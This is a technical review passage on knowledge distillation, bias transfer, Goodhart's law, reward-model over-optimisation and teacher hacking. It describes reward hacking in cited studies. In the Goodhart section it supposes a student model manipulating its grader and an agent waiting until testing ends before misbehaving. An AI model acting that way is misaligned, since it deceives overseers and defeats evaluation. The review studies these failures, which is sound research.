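The researchers also studied biases they had not planted. Models trained on ImageNet associate a chain-like pattern with the class "chainlink fence". They fine-tuned one of these models on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, none of them fences, and then laid a chain pattern over the test images. The model's predictions shifted heavily towards one class. A model trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 was unaffected.

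Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reported more hopeful results in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained one network to recognise gender in photographs of celebrities, so that its features would be strongly gendered, and three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces respectively. They then fine-tuned all four on 1,024 images to detect each of 11 other attributes, and measured bias by comparing false positive rates for women and men. The gendered network led to no more bias than the others for seven attributes, but to more for earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes.

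The inherited bias was stronger when the attribute was closely correlated with gender in the new data, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. The bias also faded with more data. The difference between the networks disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for bags under the eyes.

Wang and Russakovsky then changed the fine-tuning data. In one test, women made up 20% of the positive examples, which were people with bags under their eyes. A network called MoCo, which had learned its features from unlabelled images, was the most accurate after fine-tuning but also the most biased. Its false-positive rate was 46 percentage points lower for women than for men. When they raised the share of women among the positive examples to 30%, without changing the test data, the difference fell to 27 points. The model's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive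 example above a random negative one, stayed at 0.88. At 40%, the difference was 5 points and the AUC was 0.85.

Similar changes helped with groups missing from the original training data. The researchers fine-tuned an ImageNet model on 128 photographs of household objects, mostly from richer regions, and tested it on photographs from homes around the world. The correct object was among its five best guesses 8.4% of the time. A model pretrained on more geographically diverse images scored 13.1%. Raising the share of worldwide photographs in the fine-tuning data from 10% to 20%, which meant replacing about 13 images, increased the ImageNet model's score to 21.7%.

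Salman and colleagues froze most of the network's layers, which Wang and Russakovsky think is probably why the two studies got different results. The yellow-square experiments support this, since random squares in the new data removed the bias only when every layer could change. The contents of the new data also matter. Wang and Russakovsky's fine-tuning images showed both women and men, so training could weaken the link with gender, but Salman and colleagues often fine-tuned on images where the misleading cue never appeared.

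One of their results fits neither explanation. They pretrained a model to tell old faces from young ones on data in which most old people were men and most young people were women. They then retrained every layer on 10,000 new faces, with equal numbers of old and young men and women. The model remained more sensitive to gender than one pretrained on balanced data. Balanced data and full retraining therefore do not guarantee that a bias will disappear. This is compatible with Wang and Russakovsky's results, since they reduced such biases but did not always eliminate them.

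The original training method may also matter. Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023), in *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, measured how close a network's internal representations of objects such as surfboards were to those of men and women, before and after fine-tuning. Models trained with labels on very large datasets were more likely to keep their associations than models trained without labels. MoCo was trained without labels, which may have made its bias easier to correct.

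### Distillation under distribution shift

Most of these experiments tested a particular bias, but Zhang and colleagues compared methods more broadly in their ShiftKD benchmark. They used three datasets with mainly diversity shift and two with mainly correlation shift. By their count, they tested more than 30 methods, including 16 distillation algorithms. The rest change the training data or the optimisation. The main tests distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18.

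| Accuracy on shifted data (%) | Main shift | Teacher | Student without teacher | Plain distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | Diversity | 82.6 | 76.0 | 81.1 |
| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | Diversity | 70.7 | 63.5 | 65.4 |
| DomainNet (345 classes in six styles) | Diversity | 38.8 | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| CelebA-Blond (faces) | Correlation | 84.7 | 83.9 | 84.6 |
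| ColorMNIST (coloured digits) | Correlation | 11.9 | 11.0 | 12.9 |
| Average | | 57.8 | 53.8 | 56.3 |

None of the other 15 algorithms had a higher average than plain distillation, and three did worse than training without a teacher. One of those three, Fitnet, which makes the student match the teacher's intermediate features, still did best on CelebA-Blond. In a separate test on PACS, matching features from any of the first three stages of the teacher lowered the student's accuracy from 81.1% to between 71.7% and 75.7%, while matching the last stage raised it to 82.1%. Under diversity shift, a teacher's early features may be tied to the style of its training images.

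In ColorMNIST, the standard example of correlation shift, the link between colour and label reverses in the test data. Guessing between the two classes would score 50%, and using colour alone would score 10%. The scores show that all the models relied heavily on colour, including the student trained without a teacher, so training on the labels alone produced the shortcut as effectively as training with a teacher.

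Improving the teacher barely helped the student in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They trained one teacher with invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises features whose relation to the label varies between sources of data. Its accuracy on ColorMNIST was 26.6%, compared with 23.8% for an ordinary teacher, and their students scored 11.4% and 10.3% respectively. Distillation passed on less than half of the small improvement, because colour still predicted the label in the student's own training data.

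Zhang and colleagues describe the problem with an identity from information theory. Mutual information, I, measures how much one variable reveals about another. For the student's output S, the teacher's output T and the true label Y,

I(S; Y) = I(S; T) + I(S; Y | T) − I(S; T | Y)

Distillation aims to increase I(S; T), the information shared by student and teacher. Some of that information has nothing to do with the label, such as a common response to image style. If I(S; T) grows only because this part does, the student learns nothing more about the label. Even more information about the label does not guarantee higher accuracy. On a two-class task with balanced classes, a student that is wrong 90% of the time carries as much information about the label as one that is right 90% of the time, if each student's errors are spread evenly between the classes.

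In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) also began with improved teachers, trained with eight methods designed to stop models from relying on shortcuts. Students distilled from these teachers lost more of the teachers' resistance to shortcuts than of their ordinary accuracy. Across two language tasks and two image tasks, the students scored on average 5.1 points below their teachers on familiar data and 7.3 points below them on data where the shortcuts failed.

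Many of these students were smaller than their teachers, which could explain part of the loss. Cheng and colleagues therefore also compared the students with models of the same size, trained with the same debiasing methods but without a teacher. The distilled students scored about 1.4 points higher on familiar data and about the same on unfamiliar data. The researchers measured bias as the gap between the two scores, so by their measure distillation made the students more biased, but the gap grew mainly because accuracy on familiar data rose.

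Students of the largest teacher agreed with it less often on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. The smallest student showed the reverse pattern, and its agreement with the teacher fell as the teacher grew. A larger teacher did not reliably produce a more robust student, and transfer worked best between models of similar size.

Cheng and colleagues tried three ways to preserve more of the teachers' robustness. Training both teacher and student on cleaner or better-balanced data helped most, reducing the students' lag on unfamiliar data from 7.3 points to 5.4. Distilling in stages, through models of intermediate size, reduced it to 5.9, and starting the student from some of the teacher's weights reduced it to 6.5.

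### Do errors transfer more readily than correct answers?

A student and teacher that make the same mistakes may both have learned them from the same data. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares distilled students with two kinds of control to isolate the teacher's influence. One was an independent model that started with the teacher's initial weights but saw the training examples in a different order. The other was distilled from a fake teacher that gave every class the same probability. The researchers trained more than 4,000 models on image, sound and text data.

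Knowledge counted as transferred only if the student resembled the teacher significantly more than both controls did. The resemblance was often slight or absent. When it was substantial, agreement with the teacher usually rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on inputs it got right. This imbalance grew as the teacher's weight α increased from 0.1 to 0.9.

Part of this imbalance may be a ceiling effect. Suppose an independent model already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Distillation can then raise agreement by at most 5 points where the teacher is right, but by up to 60 where it is wrong. If the figures rise to 96% and 50%, errors have transferred more by the researchers' definition. The student's accuracy may still have improved, because the teacher is right far more often than it is wrong, and the student might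 have given a different wrong answer without distillation. The experiments used ordinary test data, so they do not show whether the imbalance grows under distribution shift.

The fake teacher, which gives every class equal probability, frequently produced the largest improvements in accuracy and loss. Under the formula for mixed supervision, a student can safely learn from it because equal probabilities make the student less confident without changing which class ranks first, as long as the teacher's weight, α, is below 1. For example, with two classes, a true probability of 0.9 and α = 0.7, the student ends up at 0.62, still favoring the correct class. Some of the benefit of distillation may therefore come from softer labels, which a developer can produce without a teacher or its mistakes.

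### Copied, amplified or lost

Let e be the teacher's error rate, c the share of its errors on which the student is also wrong, and a the share of its correct answers on which the student is wrong. The student's error rate is then

c · e + a · (1 − e)

Suppose the teacher misreads 20% of the second hospital's scans, and the student corrects a tenth of those errors but misreads 5% of the scans the teacher reads correctly. The student's error rate is then 0.9 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%, which is higher than the teacher's even though the student corrected some of the teacher's errors.

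A student is most likely to copy its teacher's errors when the teacher is confidently wrong about some inputs and the student has no labels for them, or gives those labels too little weight. Copying is even more likely when the two networks have similar designs. The student amplifies the teacher's errors when it also fails on inputs the teacher got right. Lukasik and colleagues observed this in classes the teacher had learned badly, and results from Cheng and colleagues suggest it can also happen when a small student copies a much larger teacher on data where shortcuts fail.

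A student most reliably loses an inherited error when its own training data contradict it. The data must include examples where the cue behind the error leads to the wrong answer, and training must be able to change the layers that respond to that cue. Clean data without the cue can leave the error in place, and a test set without the cue will not reveal it.

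## How can a student match its teacher better and do the task worse?

As a student learns to copy its teacher, its predictions can approach the true probabilities and then move past them. Suppose the correct answer to a type of question is "yes" 70% of the time. The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and the student starts at 0.3. Distillation moves the student towards 0.9, and the table shows its KL divergence from the teacher and from the true distribution along the way.

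| Student's probability of "yes" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from teacher | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Divergence from truth | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

The student gets closer to the teacher at every step, but after 0.7 it moves away from the truth. An engineer who can measure only the distance to the teacher sees steady progress. The finished student is still better than the untrained one, but worse than it was halfway. A student that started at 0.5 would end up worse than it began.

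Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, express the difference between the two distances as an identity. If E is half the mean squared difference between two models' outputs, then

E(truth, student) − E(teacher, student) = E(truth, teacher) + average of (truth − teacher) · (teacher − student)

The last term is negative when the student differs from the teacher in the direction of the truth. It is zero when the student copies the teacher perfectly, and the student's error then equals the teacher's.

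Hara and Hino also analysed small networks in which the truth depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They proved that strengthening this factor raises the student's true error but doesn't change its training or its measured distance from the teacher. The error rises faster when the true function is more complex. In this model, the distillation loss contains no information about what the teacher is missing, though imitation doesn't actively harm the student. A student that cannot get close to its teacher may need more capacity, but if it gets close and still does badly, it needs a better teacher.

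### Four ways a proxy can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) say in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, that these mechanisms tend to appear in roughly that order as optimisation becomes stronger.

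**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose a developer samples many answers, has the teacher score them, and trains the student on the ones with the highest scores. If each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, the top answers owe their scores partly to quality and partly to lucky errors. For normally distributed quality and error, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula

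expected quality = mean quality + (score − mean score) · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If both means are 0 and the variances are equal, the fraction is ½, so an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of only 2. But an answer that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3, so expected quality still rises with the score. Noise of this kind can't by itself explain why a student gets worse.

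A developer who knows how the teacher's errors are distributed can correct for them. The correction usually changes the answers' predicted quality but not their ranking, though Demski and Garrabrant describe a case where it changes both. Quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each score is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An answer that scores 10.5 almost certainly has a quality of 0.5, because a quality of 20.5 is practically impossible. By the same reasoning, an answer that scores −8 has a quality of 2 and is the better choice. The correction is only as good as the developer's model of the teacher's errors, and an accurate model is hard to obtain for unfamiliar data.

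**Causal Goodhart** occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers, which tend to be long. A reward model may learn to favour length, and a student trained on its scores then writes longer answers that contain no more information.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, produced an extreme case with a hand-made proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length. The proxy score rose throughout training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Most of the fall occurred because the model stopped giving answers in the required form, with the share that did so dropping from 90.0% before training to 10.9% afterwards. The answer was supposed to come last, but the responses had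 grown to fill the 256-token limit. A higher limit might have prevented some of the damage.

**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimisation leaves the range in which the proxy tracked the goal. Suppose the quality of an answer is 4x − x², where x is its length in hundreds of words, and a reward model fits a straight line to answers of up to 100 words. The best line is 3x + 1/6, which is off by at most 1/6 in that range. A student trained to raise this score will write longer and longer answers, even though quality falls after 200 words.

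| Length in words | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 200 | 6.2 | 4 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 600 | 18.2 | −12 |

The relation between length and quality does not change, so this is covariate shift, caused by the student's own training. The prompts stay the same, but the student learns to write answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model, whereas the unfamiliar scans in the earlier hospital example came from outside. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), likewise attributes the failure of learned rewards to outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data. Testing the reward model on answers collected before the student's training would not reveal the problem, because the long answers do not exist yet.

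Optimising less can limit the damage. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, which picks an answer at random from the top-scoring fraction f of a distribution the developer trusts. If the teacher's errors on that distribution have an average size of c, the teacher overrates the selected answers by at most c / f on average, because in the worst case all the error falls on them. With c = 0.1, the limit is 1 for the top tenth and 10 for the top hundredth. The developer still has to decide which distribution to trust and estimate c.

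**Adversarial Goodhart** requires an agent that manipulates the proxy. A capable student might learn to add text to its answers that persuades the grading model to give full marks. Demski and Garrabrant consider this the hardest variant to notice early, because an agent that intends to manipulate a test has a reason to wait until the testing is over.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The regressional formula assumes normal errors, which are very rarely extreme. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential function as the value grows, so enormous errors are much more common and independent noise can become harmful. In the table below, quality and both kinds of error have mean 0 and variance 1. Quality and one kind of error are normal, while the other kind of error has the heavy-tailed density 2 / (π(1 + z²)²).

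| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, expected quality is highest at a score of about 3 and falls towards 0, the average for all answers, at higher scores. A score of 100 almost certainly comes from a huge error.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved general results of this kind. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful. If the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can become negative. They estimate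 that even a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99 with the goal may then be unsafe for selecting fewer than the top 14% of candidates.

Developers who train against a reward model usually add a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, hoping to stay where the reward model is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that this may not help when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed. Suppose these errors make the starting model's answers score above t with probability 1/t². A score above a million then has probability 10⁻¹². A student that produces such an answer once in 100,000 attempts raises its average score by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 10⁻⁵ · ln(10⁻⁵ / 10⁻¹²) ≈ 0.00016, and nearly all of its answers are the same as before. If the scores were normal with variance 1, raising the average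 by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound, loosening the penalty can raise true quality without limit. They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. This makes the extreme failure unlikely for those two models, but the researchers doubt that real errors are independent of quality, as the proof assumes.

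Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal, correlated or not, and the goal varies more than the error, optimising the proxy still raises the goal. The paper also constructs a case in which the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is lowest. In that case, if the error follows a power law with exponent b, the expected goal among candidates scoring above m falls in proportion to 1 / m^(b−1). With b = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the expected goal to a quarter. A larger b, meaning a lighter tail, makes it fall faster. Judging a teacher therefore requires knowing both how heavy the tail of its errors is and whether its largest overestimates fall on the inputs where the goal is lowest, as they may when a model is most confident far from its training data.

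### Measuring over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues measured the effect in language models two years before these proofs. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model. Then they optimised language models against these proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

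They compared two ways of optimising. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and the starting model's gold reward set to zero, the gold reward followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

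The coefficient α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it disappears. The gold reward peaks at d = α / 2β for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for instance, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing from more answers would raise the proxy score and lower the gold reward.

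The best-of-n formula, chosen from data with n up to 1,000, correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more training comparisons also reduced the fall in gold reward. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since it did not increase the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because regressional Goodhart alone would never make the gold reward fall. They calculate that retraining the reward model on fresh labels at k evenly spaced stages would add βd · log k to the final gold reward, if α and β stay the same.

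These laws describe GPT-3 models scored by another model. They leave out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. The formula for reinforcement learning also can't hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

### A reward model that confuses objects

The gold reward in those experiments eventually fell, but a learned reward can also do harm while the measured success rate rises. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether a robot has followed an instruction. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it failed by opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came instead from the simulator's record of whether the robot had completed the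 task, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

Robometer had looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure by the untrained robot, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of the failures were attempts that achieved very little, which were easy to recognise. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

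Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. The formula multiplies the original probability of each attempt by e^(r/β), where r is the attempt's reward and β here is the strength of the penalty. Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than that of the attempts it can replace. Barzdukas and colleagues' rule for competing policies uses the same comparison. Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for the untrained robot's successes, 0.61 for its wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all its attempts. Training therefore favoured both successes and wrong-drawer failures, at the expense of attempts that achieved little.

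The researchers applied this rule to a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. They predicted that training would encourage the wrong choice in one of three arrangements. In that arrangement, stacks of the wrong cube rose from 20% of attempts to 69%, and in the other two they disappeared. The effect also appeared in a physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials before training with Robometer and 24.2% afterwards.

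A repair worked in the simulator. After each attempt, the researchers moved the objects not named in the instruction back to their original places, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images. Wrong-drawer failures then rose by only 1.9 points. The reward model was the same, but its inputs no longer contained the change it had wrongly scored as progress.

### Teacher hacking

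In the previous three experiments, the student learned from a score. Tiapkin and colleagues asked whether something similar happens when a student copies its teacher's probabilities, and named the effect teacher hacking. Let p_k be the student's distribution of answers after k steps of training, p_t the teacher's and ρ the true one. For a chosen measure of distance, teacher hacking occurs if, as k grows,

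distance(p_k, p_t) decreases while distance(p_k, ρ) increases.

Outside an experiment, nobody can compute the second distance, because ρ is unknown. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore used a third model, the oracle, as the ground truth. The oracle was Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The teachers and students were smaller models from the same T5 family, with 77, 250 or 800 million parameters.

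The experiment had two stages:

1. The oracle answered between 25,000 and 100,000 prompts, depending on the task, and the researchers fine-tuned both teacher and student on its answers. The student had no other direct contact with the truth.
2. The researchers distilled the teacher into the student on a larger set of 200,000 to 500,000 prompts, using the teacher's probabilities for every token. In the basic version, the teacher answered each prompt once and the student went through these fixed answers 50 times. Each pass through the data is an epoch.

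The prompts came from the datasets XSum (news summarisation), WMT-14 (English-to-German translation) and Natural Instructions (following written instructions). Throughout the second stage, the researchers measured the student's distance from the teacher (the proxy metric) and from the oracle (the golden metric) on held-out prompts.

On XSum, with the 800-million-parameter teacher and the 250-million-parameter student, the plot of the golden metric against the proxy metric was U-shaped. At first the student moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle. Later it kept approaching the teacher but moved away from the oracle, as the student in the opening example did after passing 0.7. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced forward KL with reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of distance.

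Teacher hacking differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model improves only on its training examples. The student also matches the teacher better on held-out prompts, so the usual validation test does not reveal the problem. In practice, the two were sometimes hard to tell apart. With the largest teacher and the smallest student, the distance from the teacher rose slightly on held-out prompts, which is overfitting. With the middle-sized teacher and the smallest student, the distance levelled off. The researchers counted this second case as teacher hacking, although their definition requires the distance to decrease.

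### What prevented it

Teacher hacking did not appear when the answers were new in every epoch, whether the teacher or the student wrote them. When the student wrote new answers for 10% of the training batches and the rest came from the fixed set, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising. At 50%, the researchers saw no teacher hacking. Training on the fixed answers for only one to three epochs also avoided the problem. On-policy distillation can still fail in another way, because a teacher may misjudge text that the student wrote.

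The variety of the prompts mattered too. When the number of training answers stayed the same but came from half the prompts with two answers each, or a fifth with five each, the student ended up further from the oracle on XSum and Natural Instructions. Using fewer prompts made almost no difference on the translation task, perhaps because the sentences were short and the prompts were already not very diverse. Keeping all the prompts and collecting two or three answers to each, which makes a larger dataset, reduced the harm on all three tasks.

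A student that starts out closer to the truth than its teacher must get worse if it eventually matches the teacher, however fresh or varied the data are. Tiapkin and colleagues mention this case but consider it less realistic, since the teacher is usually the larger and better model. It becomes more plausible when a developer uses the teacher on unfamiliar data, where the teacher's advantage may disappear.

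### A warning sign that needs no oracle

With fresh data, the student's distance from the teacher followed a power law. If the distance after k epochs is C · k^(−a), then

log(distance) = log C − a · log k

so the plot is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, and each doubling of the training time reduces the distance by the same percentage. With fixed data, the distance departed from this line at about the time teacher hacking began. A developer can measure the distance from the teacher on held-out prompts without knowing the truth, so a bend in the line could serve as a signal to stop or to collect new answers.

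In the experiment on prompt variety, using fewer prompts hardly changed the student's distance from the teacher but increased its distance from the oracle. Two training runs can therefore have nearly the same curve for distance from the teacher and do different amounts of harm, and such a signal can miss the difference. The signal also depends on the student's progress slowing down. In the opening example, the student could pass the truth without any change in how it approaches the teacher.

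### How far the result extends

The largest student in these experiments had 250 million parameters, far fewer than the language models that companies distil in 2026, and the results do not show how the effect changes with scale. The ground truth came from an oracle model, Flan-T5-XL, which may be easier for the teacher and student to imitate than human writers because all three models belong to the same family. A summary that is less probable under Flan-T5-XL is also not necessarily worse. Tiapkin and colleagues measured distances between distributions and did not test whether people would find the student's answers less useful.

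The training and held-out prompts also came from the same datasets, so the teacher stayed close to its home distribution. The experiment shows that even under these favourable conditions, a student can move away from the truth if it trains on the same answers for long enough. It does not measure how much sooner or more severely this would happen on a target distribution where the teacher makes more mistakes.

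## Why does a teacher misjudge text that the student wrote?

A student trained only on its teacher's answers gets little practice at continuing its own text. If it has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it completes 100 steps without one only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). After a mistake, the text so far no longer resembles anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely.

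On-policy distillation avoids this by training the student on text it wrote itself. But the teacher then has to score text it would never have written, which may be very different from its training data, so whichever model writes the text, the other has to work from unfamiliar prefixes.

### Compounding errors and DAgger

This problem is older than language models. In imitation learning, a program learns a task such as driving by copying an expert's recorded actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, compared two ways of training such a program for a task with T steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the learner's error rate in the situations on which it trains. The learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

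T²ε, if the learner trains on situations the expert got into

uTε, if the learner trains on situations it got into itself

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

A simple model shows where the square comes from. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of leaving the road at each step and never gets back. It spends an average of 0.53 steps off the road in a 10-step task and 37 in a 100-step task. That is about 70 times as many for a task ten times as long, because a longer task gives the learner more chances to leave the road and more time off it. A learner that always got back after one step would average about 0.1 steps off the road in the 10-step task and 1 in the 100-step task.

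To obtain the second bound, Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken.
3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data and trains a new learner on the whole collection.
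4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, the developer keeps the learner that does best on validation data.

DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Song and Zheng point out that on-policy distillation applies the same idea to text, though it usually trains on the student's newest answers instead of keeping all the old ones.

The second bound is only better if u is small, which requires an expert that can recover from the learner's mistakes. A human driver who finds the car on the grass knows how to steer back. If the expert can't recover, u can grow in proportion to T, and the second bound is no better than the first. A language model may be unable to recover when it has to continue a half-finished, mistaken proof.

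### When the teacher's own text is enough

Errors don't always compound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) studies learners that train only on recorded demonstrations, using the logarithmic loss, which is also the standard loss for language models. It proves that these learners don't necessarily need more demonstrations for longer tasks, provided that the total reward has a fixed range, as when an answer is either right or wrong, and that the same parameters control every step.

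The calculation with 0.99¹⁰⁰ is still correct, but it assumes that the error rate per step stays at 1% as the task gets longer. Longer demonstrations also contain more training examples. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues' result implies that the learner's chance of departing from the expert at least once during the task depends on the number of demonstrations and the learner's complexity. The error rate per step should therefore fall as the task gets longer. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the learner worse relative to the expert. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

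The main theorems also assume that the learner can represent the expert exactly. A small student usually can't represent a much larger teacher, so some error remains at each step however many answers the teacher provides. There is therefore still a reason to train on the student's own text and to examine how well the teacher scores it.

### The teacher as a reward model

On-policy distillation often minimises the reverse KL divergence between student and teacher at each prefix. This uses the teacher as a reward model, although nobody trained it to be one. Here h is the prefix, a is a possible next token, and π_S and π_T are the student's and teacher's probabilities.

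1. The reverse KL at h is Σ π_S(a | h) · log π_S(a | h) − Σ π_S(a | h) · log π_T(a | h), summed over all tokens.
2. The first sum is minus the student's entropy, which measures how widely the student spreads its probability. The second is the average of log π_T(a | h) over the tokens the student might choose.
3. Minimising the divergence therefore means maximising the average of log π_T(a | h) plus the student's entropy. This is reinforcement learning with the reward r(h, a) = log π_T(a | h) and a bonus for variety.
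4. Many implementations use only the token the student actually chose. They compute its advantage, A = log π_T(a | h) − log π_S(a | h), then make the token more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

For example, suppose the student gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Their advantages are 0.59 and −1.61. The average under the student's probabilities is −0.51, which is minus the KL divergence. Since a divergence can't be negative, the average advantage at any prefix is never above zero. Training mostly pushes down the probability of what the student writes, and the text that it pushes down least becomes more likely relative to the rest.

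This reward is high whenever the next token is predictable to the teacher, given a prefix that the student wrote. It doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. The update also treats the prefix as fixed, so it doesn't penalize an early token for the problems that token causes later.

A teacher that outperforms its student can still make the student worse at first. Song and Zheng describe a proof that one step of reverse-KL training can lower the student's expected reward in this case. This can happen, for example, when a problem has one wrong answer and two correct methods, and the student and teacher prefer different methods.

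| | Correct, method 1 | Correct, method 2 | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Teacher's probability | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Advantage | −2.08 | 1.70 | −0.22 |
| Student after a small step | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.52 |

The step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by e^(0.1A) and rescales them to add up to one. The student's average advantage is −0.77, so the wrong answer, whose advantage is −0.22, is above average and becomes more likely. The student's accuracy falls from 50% to 48%, although the teacher's is 60%. If training continued until the student matched the teacher, its accuracy would reach 60%. In a real run, the student's text changes during training, and the teacher's preferences may differ on the new text.

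### A successful run and a collapsed one

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this view to explain why on-policy distillation sometimes works well and sometimes produces a student that writes endless repetitive text. The paper compares two pairs of small language models on mathematics. In the first pair, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which its developers had made by applying reinforcement learning to that same student model. In the second, Qwen3-4B taught Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions.

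Each run had 100 rounds. In each round, the student wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems and the teacher scored every token. The researchers then tested the models on 90 problems from the 2024 to 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Answers cut off at the limit | Answers with severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **JustRL-1.5B as teacher** | | | | |
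| Teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Student before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Student after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| **Qwen3-4B as teacher** | | | | |
| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The first student nearly caught up with its teacher. The second became slightly more accurate, but almost all of its answers hit the 8,192-token limit and more than a third were severely repetitive, problems that its teacher's text almost never had.

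The training curves did not reveal the collapse, since the loss and the average advantage settled as smoothly in the collapsed run as in the successful one. The student's answers to a given problem became more alike in both runs, but much more so in the collapsed one. The trained students' answers were also quite probable under the original students, which suggests that training amplified existing behaviour in both cases.

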